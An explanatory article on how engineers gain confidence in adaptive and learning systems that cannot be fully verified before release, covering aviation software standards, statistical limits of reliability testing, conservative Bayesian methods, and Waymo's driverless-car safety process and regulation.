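# How engineers assure adaptive systems that cannot be fully tested before release

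## What is pre-deployment verification, and why can some systems not have it?

Pre-deployment verification means showing that a system meets its specified requirements before it goes into use. Makers of aircraft software do this with written requirements, reviews and tests, and regulators do not let the software fly until it is done. Engineers cannot fully verify some other systems before release. A self-driving car meets more traffic situations than any test programme can stage. The software that picks the next video on a large platform retrains on what people watched yesterday, and some medical software and experimental flight controllers adjust themselves as they run, so the system in use can differ from the one that was tested.

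Engineers release many of these systems anyway. To keep them acceptably safe, they restrict where a system may operate, release it gradually, monitor it in service and correct it when it goes wrong. Their goal is assurance, which is justified confidence that a system is acceptably safe, whatever evidence that confidence is based on. Verification is one way to get assurance. It is the main way for civil aviation software, so that software is the clearest example of what verification requires.

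### How verification works in aircraft software

Developers get most software on commercial aircraft approved by following a guidance document called DO-178. RTCA, an American standards body, published the current edition, DO-178C, in 2011, and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, issues the same text as ED-12C. First, engineers work out what each aircraft system has to do and what could happen if it failed. From that analysis they write requirements, some of which the software must meet. For example, one requirement might be that the crew gets a warning when cabin pressure drops too low. The software team breaks this into more exact requirements (which sensor, what pressure, how many milliseconds), writes code to meet them and tests the code against them. The team links each detailed requirement to the broader one it came from, and each test to the requirement it checks. Because the requirement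 specifies the correct output, a tester can write down the expected result before running the test.

The worse a failure would be, the more evidence the regulator wants. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. In *Making the Implicit Explicit*, a NASA study of the reasoning behind the document, Holloway counts 71 objectives at Level A and 26 at Level D, while Level E has none.

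Some of the extra objectives concern coverage, a measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised. At Level C the tests must run every statement in the program at least once. At Level B they must also drive every decision in the code to each of its possible outcomes. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose an alarm sounds only if the aircraft is low, the landing gear is up and the throttle is back. Three yes-or-no conditions make eight combinations, but four tests satisfy the Level A rule: all three true, then each one false in turn. With ten such conditions there are 1,024 combinations, but eleven tests are enough. Holloway explained in an earlier paper, *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* (2012), that the committee behind the rule would have liked to explore all the logic but settled for less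 because that was impractical.

Even at Level A, then, engineers do not test everything. A small number of tests is convincing because the tests are based on a chain of requirements. Measuring coverage also helps check that chain, since code that no requirement-based test has reached may do something no requirement calls for.

All this establishes that the software is correct, meaning that it meets its requirements, but correct software can still be dangerous. Holloway identifies an implicit assumption in the guidance that an earlier safety analysis has supplied a complete set of requirements, including everything needed for safety. If it has, software that meets its requirements is safe enough. Holloway notes that this inference holds in this setting but not in general.

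The method has a strong record. Holloway wrote in 2012 that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. The method's weak point is the specification, as the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 have since shown. In both, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification wrongly allowed it to push the nose down repeatedly on the reading of one faulty sensor.

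### Where the premise fails

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016) states that pre-deployment verification depends on engineers being able to specify, predict and verify a system's correct behaviour before operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored the study because flight controls that change their own behaviour put that premise in doubt. The premise also fails in fields outside aviation, and self-adjustment is only one of the causes.

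Sometimes the dangerous events are too rare to turn up in testing. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, mention targets in traditional safety engineering of one unsafe failure in a million hours, or fewer, but a test rig that runs day and night for a year covers only 8,760 hours. Engineers can still test for a rare event if they know what it is. Aircraft requirements name engine fires, for example, so testers can simulate one. Verification is much harder when nobody knows which rare events to simulate. A driverless car may handle a million ordinary junctions and then meet a mattress sliding off a lorry in low sun. Measuring how often such surprises end in a crash would take far more driving than a test programme can supply.

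In other cases engineers cannot list the situations the system will face, so they cannot write the requirements. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so its designers must limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important safeguard may be a way to disable the robot before they start work. The robot needs a different safety analysis for each use, and another buyer may have yet another use in mind. Even a simple component can raise this problem. One of the three authors advised on a flat electric motor for cars, which a manufacturer might fit to each wheel, to the rear axle alone, or to the axle and both front wheels. Analysing every possible arrangement proved harder than analysing one actual design.

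Machine learning makes this problem more common, because developers often use it for tasks whose rules they cannot write down. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace companies, give the example of seeing through poor visibility from a helicopter or aeroplane. They point out that the intended behaviour of such a system comes from its training data rather than from a written list of requirements.

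Lastly, a test result describes the system on the day of the test, and the system or its surroundings may change afterward. Wilkinson and colleagues explain that the adjustable settings of a controller that learns in flight can take infinitely many values even within a narrow range, so no one can test them all. The tester also no longer knows what output to expect, because learning has moved the controller into an internal state that nobody can observe. A system that doesn't change can have a similar problem. A spam filter that caught nearly all spam in trials will catch less a few months later if spammers have learned to word their messages differently.

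A recommender platform, which chooses the videos, posts or products each user sees, has all of these problems. A single recommendation rarely causes serious harm. But suppose a service makes a billion recommendations a day and one in ten million does serious harm, say by adding to a run of self-harm videos shown to a distressed teenager. A trial of a hundred thousand recommendations would almost certainly find nothing, while the live service would do such harm a hundred times a day. Engineers also cannot list all the inputs, since people upload new material every minute and every user has a different history. The system and its users keep changing each other, too. The model retrains on clicks, creators notice which titles do well and write more like them, and the next round of training uses material that the last round helped produce. A more basic problem is that no requirement specifies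 which video is right for a given person on a given evening, so testers have nothing to compare the output with.

### Learned systems, learning systems and frontier AI

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in 2024, distinguishes learned systems, which finish training before release and then stay fixed, from learning systems, which keep changing their own behaviour while in use. Many machines that change their behaviour belong to neither group. For example, a controller may look up its settings in a table according to airspeed and temperature. Wilkinson and colleagues do not count such a controller as adaptive, because engineers worked out every entry in advance and can verify each one by standard methods.

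Engineers can examine each version of a learned system before release, monitor it in service, and collect data there to train a better one, but under the roadmap each new version has to go through safety assurance again. They must also anticipate the full range of conditions the system will meet during its life. A learning system has no stable version to examine, so assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The FAA treats that as a lower-priority research problem, and in 2024 expected it to stay at an early stage for more than three years.

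Even a frozen system can be hard to verify if it contains a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from thousands or more numerical weights set during training. According to the roadmap, the chain of requirements breaks at the network because engineers cannot derive the weights from a requirement or trace them back to one. Coverage also becomes a poor measure of how thorough the testing was. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case can score 100 per cent. They report that EASA, the European regulator, will at first accept only models trained offline on labelled examples, and will keep them out of the two most critical levels.

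Aviation has not yet settled on a replacement for the missing evidence. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists ED-324, the group's standard for machine learning in aeronautical systems, as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI.

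Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, fit the FAA's division badly. A frontier model counts as a learned system because its weights do not change while it answers a question. But its developer updates it often, and under aviation's rule each update would need fresh assurance before release. The FAA accepts that this requirement limits how often aircraft manufacturers can issue updates. Frontier developers work at a much faster pace, and McDermid and colleagues add that users can adapt the models after release. Users can also change a model's behaviour considerably without changing its weights, by giving it long instructions, documents or access to other software.

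A frontier model can also be put to many uses. McDermid and colleagues mention adapting a language model to plan voyages for crewless ships, and the same underlying model might also tutor children or write software. Developers mostly test what a model can do, apart from any particular use. Those tests are informative, but they don't tell a safety engineer what happens if the ship's plan is wrong. So although a frontier model lacks the constant internal change that makes learning systems hardest to assure, most of the other difficulties remain, because nobody has listed its uses and a tested version may be replaced within months.

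### What engineers use instead

Each practice used in place of verification limits the harm a failure can do, gathers evidence about how the system behaves, or helps engineers correct failures faster. None of these practices proves that a system is safe.

Operating limits reduce harm by keeping a system out of conditions that nobody has examined. A self-driving car has an operational design domain, which specifies the places, speeds and weather in which it may drive. For an adaptive flight controller, Wilkinson and colleagues recommend keeping each learned setting within a range that engineers have checked. Limits do little about rare events that happen within them, such as a mattress falling off a lorry on a permitted street in good weather.

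A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. Engineers have to write down their claims, evidence and assumptions so that others can challenge them. Holloway gives the example of an argument that engineers have eliminated every hazard they identified, which assumes that they identified every credible hazard. For a system whose operating conditions nobody can fully list, that assumption is the one most likely to be false.

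Staged rollout means releasing a system to a growing share of users, places or conditions, and deciding at each stage whether to continue. A fault that testing missed then reaches a few people first, and engineers can stop the rollout before it reaches everyone if somebody notices the fault in time.

Monitoring is meant to detect problems once a system is in use. Staff may study records from the field, or engineers may build in a runtime monitor, a simpler component that watches the system in operation and can limit it or switch it off. The monitor often hands control to a simpler fallback controller that engineers trust. The FAA's research topics include the question of why, if the backup can guarantee safe performance, it is not the primary system. A designer can reply that the backup is safe but does the job less well, though someone still has to show that the backup is safe.

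Under controlled change, a developer and a regulator can agree beforehand which updates the developer may make without a new approval and how to test each one. This lets repairs go out quickly without leaving every change to the developer's judgement.

Incident reporting collects accounts of harm and near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), so that after a failure in one place, engineers can repair the same fault wherever it exists. It needs something to go wrong first, so it suits systems whose early failures are small enough to survive.

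## How much can testing and a clean record prove?

When engineers cannot verify a system before release, they can still run it, count its failures and estimate how often it will fail later. Even a run with no failures is weaker evidence than it looks, and it is usually far too weak by itself when failures must be extremely rare.

### The 3/p rule

Suppose a system has the same small chance p of failing in every hour of use, whatever happened in earlier hours. It survives one hour with probability 1 − p and n hours with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−pn) when p is small. So if the true failure rate is p or worse, the chance of n hours without a failure is at most e^(−pn). An engineer who wants 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p makes the test long enough to bring that chance down to 5 per cent. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so pn has to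 equal 3, and the number of failure-free hours needed is

n ≈ 3/p.

For example, engineers need about 3,000 hours without a failure, or four months of continuous running, to claim fewer than one failure per thousand hours. If the system fails once, they need about 4,700 hours in total. The same rule works for miles, flights or any other unit of use.

The 95 per cent figure means that a system with a failure rate of p or worse would pass the test at most one time in twenty. A system that passes does not necessarily have a 95 per cent chance of being good, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

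For civil aircraft, engineers most often quote a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it by the 3/p rule takes three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need about 340 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even with so strict a limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that only just met it would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from just one of the many critical systems on board.

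*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation, calculates how many miles self-driving cars must be driven to show that they are safe. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles, so a company needs about 275 million miles without a death to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars are at least as safe. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. If some deaths occur during the test, and the company wants to claim that its cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers, it needs about five billion miles. Cars exactly that much safer would kill about 43 people over that distance. Zhao, Salako and colleagues use Kalra and Paddock's results as a benchmark in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020).

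### Attempts to shorten the test

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded that cleverer methods could not avoid these long test times. They used a stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114,000 years with ten. Fault-tolerant systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

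Most programs improve during testing because programmers repair each fault they find. A reliability growth model uses the times between past failures to predict how reliable the program has become after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure on each input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent as programmers removed bugs. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the flight target, and the last would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

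Littlewood and Strigini explain that debugging slows down like this because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first. Each later repair therefore takes longer to reach and improves reliability less. In a large software study they cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much harm that fault could do.

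Testing faster than real time helps if a system receives inputs only rarely. If it gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year test would take about 16 months. A flight-control computer processes ten or more inputs every second, so testing it this way saves almost no time.

Designers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote on each output. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and fail independently, two of them will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But different teams tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Engineers also cannot use a short test to establish that joint failures are rare enough. Suppose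 each of three versions fails once in 100,000 hours, so that independence predicts a joint failure about once in three billion hours. If joint failures actually happen once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably not reveal one, and engineers who assumed independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of about 300.

This left Butler and Finelli with two options, neither of which they liked. Engineers could accept much weaker reliability requirements or stop expecting experiments to show that a system meets the strong ones. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that demonstrating ultra-high reliability through statistical testing is very hard, although it recommends such testing for software.

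### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini preferred a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a prior (how believable each possible failure rate is before the test) and updates it on the results. Suppose an assessor knows nothing about the system and treats every failure rate as equally believable, which statisticians call a flat prior. After t₀ hours without a failure, a rate λ becomes less believable in proportion to e^(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted so long. Averaging over all the rates gives the chance of lasting another t hours:

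chance of survival = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

This probability is one half when t equals t₀. For example, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 99 per cent chance of surviving the next 10 hours, an even chance of surviving the next 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of surviving the next million. To have an even chance of surviving the next billion hours, it must already have run for a billion hours without failing.

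A more confident prior gives a more favorable forecast, but then most of the confidence comes from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini describe an assessor who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand. The assessor must have nearly that much confidence in the system before testing begins.

They then looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, and found each kind too weak. If a company has made n similar products and all of them met the requirement, an assessor with no other information should put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still one in twelve, and the new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. A mathematical proof can contain a mistake, and even a correct proof applies only to a description of the system and its surroundings, which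 may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, though in their view not dramatically.

Extremely reliable software can still exist. The American telephone switches of the 1980s reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, and airliners have the good record that Holloway described. But people learned how reliable these systems were only by using many copies over many years, and such evidence comes too late to help decide whether to release the first copy.

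### Conservative Bayesian inference

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a way to use prior evidence without exaggerating it in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The method is now known as conservative Bayesian inference. An ordinary Bayesian analysis needs a probability for every possible failure rate. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so analysts often pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the data contain few or no failures, the answer depends heavily on that curve. In the conservative method, the assessor makes only one or two statements, and the analysis assumes the worst about everything they leave open.

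In a case from Zhao and colleagues' 2020 paper, a company sets its engineers a goal, g, of a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers. Before any driving on public roads, the assessor must defend a statement such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the car meets the goal". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method searches for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim the company wants to make, here that the death rate is below the human rate, p.

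If nobody has died in the test, the worst prior turns out to be very simple. It puts the whole 90 per cent exactly at g, since that is the worst a car can do while still meeting the goal. It puts the other 10 per cent just above p, where a car is too dangerous but only barely, so it has the best chance of getting through the test without a death. No probability goes to the rates between g and p, because cars with those rates would make the claim true. After n miles without a death, and with c for the assessor's initial confidence, Bayes' theorem gives

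confidence = c·e^(−gn) / [c·e^(−gn) + (1 − c)·e^(−pn)].

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives the distance the company must drive:

| Confidence before the test that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers | Miles without a death needed to claim it is at least as safe as human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 476 million |
| 50 per cent | 273 million |
| 90 per cent | 69 million |
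| 95 per cent | none |

Zhao and colleagues report the figures for 10 and 90 per cent, and the other two follow from the formula. Strong prior evidence cuts Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles by three quarters, while weak evidence increases the mileage required. In the last row, an assessor who starts at 95 per cent needs no test at all. One who starts at 90 per cent needs 69 million miles of driving to gain another five points, so nearly all the confidence comes from whatever justified the prior.

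Such a strong prior belief could be hard to justify. Zhao and colleagues suggest that support for it might come from a simple safety subsystem, free of machine learning, that can bring the car to a safe stop and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. Past experience could help too, if enough similar subsystems had passed similar checks and then proved sound in long use. But they concede that nobody yet knows how to support a belief as strong as self-driving cars need. Their method also cannot support any claim better than the engineering goal, however many miles the cars drive. It is more practical when the stakes are lower. For a farm or factory vehicle that is allowed to fail once in a thousand miles, a strong prior reduces the requirement to less than a thousand failure-free miles.

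A single death during the test changes the result considerably. Suppose a company wants to claim a death rate a little over a third of the human one. After one death, it needs 1.15 billion miles with a flat prior, and 3.9 billion with the conservative method and a 90 per cent prior. The worst prior is also different now. Under it, a car that meets the goal is almost perfect and would almost never cause a death, so the death is strong evidence that the car does not meet the goal. To limit this effect, the assessor must also state the lowest death rate that any car could achieve, given that tyres and engines sometimes fail. Zhao and colleagues used one death per million billion miles.

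### Bootstrapping and the risk to the public

If a company cannot drive enough miles before release, it might collect the rest during a staged rollout. Engineers call this bootstrapping, because each period of safe operation justifies a little more exposure. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalized the idea mathematically in 2022. According to Salako and Muhammad's *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), the 2022 method uses conservative inference to set a lower limit on the chance of getting through a limited period ahead without a failure. That limit rises as the safe record grows, so the operator can expand the rollout.

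Without prior evidence, bootstrapping does not make success more likely. Under a flat prior, the chance of extending a clean record to a thousand times its length is one in a thousand, however small the steps, because the chances of surviving each step multiply to the same number. Going slowly still limits the damage if the system fails, as in any staged rollout.

The outlook is much better if an assessor can defend 90 per cent confidence that the system's risk is negligible over the whole programme. The worst-case chance of failure is then 10 per cent, whether over the whole programme or in the first stage alone. After one safe stage, the worst case for another stage of the same length is 2.6 per cent, and after ten safe stages it is about 0.4 per cent. It falls because a very dangerous system would probably have failed already, and a slightly dangerous one probably won't fail in the next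 stage.

Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, objects that testing for safety without a driver in the car is unsafe, and that bootstrapping doesn't fix this. Other people on the road bear the risk while the company finds out how large it is. The calculation supports his objection to the first stage, when there is no record yet and the 10 per cent depends entirely on the prior. A company with poor prior evidence would be putting the public at risk to get its first good evidence.

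A defender of bootstrapping can reply that human drivers are dangerous too. Over 275 million miles, a car as safe as a human driver would cause about three deaths on average, the same as the drivers it replaced. The test adds danger only if the car is worse, and in that case the company can limit the harm by stopping early. A car ten times as dangerous as a human driver, for example, would cause a death about every nine million miles. This reply has some force, but somebody still has to die before the company learns that the car is bad, which is Koopman's objection. The company therefore needs good evidence before the first driverless mile.

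It can get some of that evidence with a safety driver, who sits in the car and takes over when it makes a mistake. That protects the public, but the record then shows how the car and driver perform together. Zhao and colleagues warn that as the car improves, the driver is likely to trust it more and pay less attention, so the record may not show how the car would perform alone.

### When an old record still applies

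All these calculations assume that the system stays the same. Developers of self-driving cars update their software repeatedly during testing, and after each update it is unclear how much the old miles still count. In a 2020 paper, Zhao and colleagues consider a car that receives an update after covering the 69 million miles from the earlier example. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, all the old miles count and the company needs no more. If the assessor is 99 per cent certain, the company needs about 19 million new miles without a death, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million. This last figure is larger than the 69 million that the original version needed because the assessor was 90 per cent confident that the original met its goal, but believes only that the update is probably no worse than the original.

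The same figures apply when a company moves unchanged software to a new city. A test record is evidence about future use only if the test matched the operational profile, which is how often each kind of situation arises in real use. A million miles on dry suburban roads are little evidence of how a car will perform in a city centre in winter. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could not use reliability measured in one environment to calculate reliability in another, because they had no measure of how demanding each environment was.

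A trend of improvement across earlier versions cannot replace a record of the current one. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of reports from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company. The reports covered 528 disengagements, occasions when a human driver took over from the software. The best models predicted a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement, a forecast that is useful for planning tests. But if the latest update had made the car much worse, the forecast would not change until the next disengagement. Disengagements are also a poor measure of danger, because cautious drivers take over unnecessarily and inattentive drivers miss hazards that happen to cause no harm.

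The 3/p rule also assumes that each mile or test is independent of the last. Real failures often come in clusters, for instance when a car meets fog that lasts all morning. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show that ignoring this clustering can make a forecast extremely optimistic, because a system whose failures cluster can run for a long time without failing and still have a high overall failure rate. Salako and Muhammad found that if the assessor has even a small doubt about independence, more failure-free tests at first raise the worst-case confidence but eventually lower it towards zero, because a long spell of easy conditions becomes a more plausible explanation for a very long run of successes.

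### Scenario tests and incomplete records

Because driving enough miles is impractical, developers also test cars in selected dangerous situations, such as a child running out from behind a van, often in a simulator. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody has a sound rule for when to stop such tests, or a way to estimate the remaining risk from the results. A developer may test every scenario on a list and still not know how often the car would crash on an ordinary trip. To work that out, the developer must weight the failure rate in each type of scenario by how often that type occurs in real driving.

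Scenario tests don't always find more of the important faults than random samples of real driving do. Suppose engineers run 10,000 scenario tests on a car, 100 for each of 100 types of scenario, and the car has one fault, which causes a failure in 1 per cent of the cases of a single type. The scenario tests have a 63 per cent chance of finding the fault, however common that type is in real driving. If the type makes up one in 10,000 real driving situations, a random sample of 10,000 situations would include it about once and would almost certainly miss the fault. If the type makes up a fifth of real driving, the sample would include it about 2,000 times and would almost certainly find the fault. The two methods suit different faults, and the faults that random sampling finds are usually the ones that would have caused the most failures in service.

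Simulation adds another uncertainty, whether its results match those on the road, and Zhao and colleagues propose a way to measure it. In their invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4 per cent, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated ones, a rate of 2.25 per cent. The developer wants 95 per cent confidence that the two estimates agree to within two percentage points, but the data give only 83 per cent. Doubling the number of simulations raises this to 91 per cent. The simulator passes only after the developer improves it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9 per cent. The check works because near misses are fairly common. It could not show whether the simulator gets the rate of deaths right, because 500 road scenarios would almost certainly include none.

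Even a long record from real roads can mislead if it omits the type of failure. Salako and Muhammad consider a runtime monitor that either allows a self-driving car's plans or intervenes. It can fail by missing a hazard or by intervening for no reason. If the monitor has never failed, its log supports the same claim whether or not it distinguishes the two types. After one failure, the results can differ greatly. In one case, the monitor had made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure. An analysis that accounted for the type of failure required another ten trillion correct decisions to restore the earlier confidence, about a thousand times as many as an analysis that ignored the type.

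Under a weaker prior, no number of further successes was enough. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor never intervenes needlessly, a single needless intervention could mean that this monitor isn't a good one. An analyst who sees only "one failure" can't account for that possibility, so a method meant to be conservative can give an optimistic result. When the log doesn't give the failure types, Salako and Muhammad advise calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result. Better logs would avoid the problem, but some failures are hard to classify even with full data. After the monitor has braked, for example, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed otherwise, so analysts have to reconstruct it.

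## What do self-driving companies show before they remove the driver?

When Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, its cars had driven a little over 20 million miles on public roads. Kalra and Paddock had calculated that self-driving cars would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo instead relied on hazard analysis, simulation and supervised driving, and later compared its crash record with that of human drivers. According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025), the company repeats its assessment before every safety-relevant software update, new vehicle or new area.

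### From choosing the streets to driving them

Waymo begins with the operational design domain, the conditions in which the car may drive, because most other requirements depend on it. For example, *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that a car for fast roads must see further ahead than one for residential streets with a 25 mph limit. The car does not take trips that would leave the permitted area. If it meets weather it was not designed for, it must come to a safe stop without human help.

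Engineers then look for ways the car could cause harm. They may start from an accident and work back to its possible causes, or start from a broken part and work forward to the effects. Waymo also uses system-theoretic process analysis to find accidents in which every part works as designed but the parts interact badly. Engineers turn the findings into requirements. Since nobody is in the driver's seat to take over, the car has duplicate steering and braking actuators, and a second computer can stop it if the main one fails.

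Waymo can verify much of the hardware conventionally, but it relies heavily on simulation to test driving behaviour. In one kind of test, another road user suddenly creates a conflict, such as by pulling out. Engineers compare the software's response with that of a simulated human driver who is unimpaired and looking at the hazard. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers run each candidate version through the scenarios for its operational design domain and count the collisions and serious injuries. They also run new software on recordings of past drives to estimate how often it would crash in ordinary service. Closed-course tests help check the simulator, for example by showing whether a real car brakes as hard as the simulated one.

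Companies next test the car on public roads with a safety driver. To judge the car by itself, Waymo simulates what would have happened if the driver had not taken over. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles of driving. That was enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of minor collisions, but serious collisions are much rarer. The simulation also depends on assumptions about how other drivers and pedestrians would have reacted, and Waymo acknowledges that nobody can model this with certainty.

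The simulation is necessary because the supervised record alone shows little about how well the car drives on its own. Chen and Shladover (2024) found in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* that self-driving cars with safety drivers crashed about as often in San Francisco as human drivers did. A good safety driver could produce that result even if the self-driving system were mediocre.

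### The release decision

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list the twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before it approves a release.

| Criterion | What Waymo assesses |
|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and met the resulting requirements |
| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could succeed, and how much harm would follow |
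| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its check, and the risk from any that has not |
| Collision avoidance | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, against a reference driver |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected collisions per million miles at each severity, against human rates |
| Impeded progress | How often the car stops improperly, gets stranded or holds up traffic |
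| Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law in tests and in service |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve known risks on time |
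| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet in service, with the power to suspend it |

Nobody can list every situation in advance. Engineers partly address this in the high-severity assessment by tracking how often they discover a new kind of dangerous scenario. If such discoveries have become rare, the undiscovered kinds are probably rare too, though any of them could still kill someone.

Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets, arguing that companies and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. An outsider can therefore see what Waymo considers but not how good a result has to be.

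Each method has an owner inside the company who reports on the new version. A steering committee of senior leaders turns the reports into a recommendation, and a Safety Board of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams decides. The board approves the targets before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to relax them after a disappointing result. The board doesn't combine the twelve results into a single score, and no criterion formally outranks the others, so a poor result on one need not stop a release. However, Favarò and colleagues report that a single event can block an entire deployment or restrict one already under way, and that both have happened.

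The board can also approve a version with conditions. It might rule out driving in dense fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, or give more of those miles to a city Waymo knows well. Waymo first installs the new software on part of the fleet, and staff check whether it performs as predicted. After release, on-call engineers can take some or all of the cars off the road at any hour.

Removing the safety driver gets the most detailed review. In a new city, Waymo usually carries its own employees before it opens the service to the public. It also started slowly in Arizona. In early 2020 it gave 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week there, of which 5 to 10 per cent, or between 50 and 200, had no driver.

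This arrangement's main weakness is that Waymo judges its own product. The people who write its safety case did not develop the methods they assess, and another reviewer checks their work for bias, but that reviewer is also internal.

### Safety cases and permits

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles that the safety organisation UL first published in 2020, is one way to expose a company's reasoning to outside challenge. Koopman, who objected to bootstrapping, was its main technical author. A company following the standard must write a safety case covering the vehicle's whole life, and must address each hazard on the standard's long lists or give a reason for leaving it out. It must also get an independent assessment and keep measuring whether the safety case's assumptions hold in service. UL 4600 does not prescribe a design or set a maximum crash rate, so two companies could both follow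 it and accept different levels of risk. American federal law doesn't require companies to use it. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) describes Waymo's own approach.

In California, a driverless taxi company needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where the cars may drive, and the Public Utilities Commission regulates the passenger service. On 21 November 2025, the DMV approved a larger operational design domain for Waymo, which then submitted the approved map to the commission. For an expansion earlier that year, Waymo also revised its passenger safety plan. The DMV's rules at the time left much of the safety judgement to the company, which certified that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. The company also had to provide a communication link to the car and a plan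 for dealing with police and firefighters. The state could still withdraw permission, as it did in 2023 from Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This is a higher standard than the average for all drivers, which includes those who are tired or drunk. Each authorised vehicle must also have an organisation that is legally responsible for how it drives. In 2025 the government said it would allow small driverless passenger services from spring 2026 and bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

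The United Nations' Regulation 157 covers cars that drive themselves in a lane while a person stays ready to take over, so it does not permit an empty driver's seat. The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025) finds that both define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and use human driving as the baseline. Only the EU regulation ties its acceptance criteria to the operational design domain, the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to drive. The domain matters because a crash rate that would be good on a motorway could be poor in a quiet suburb, or the reverse. UN negotiators have also drafted a wider regulation that includes driverless vehicles and requires a safety case, and scheduled a vote on it for June 2026.

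### The record after release

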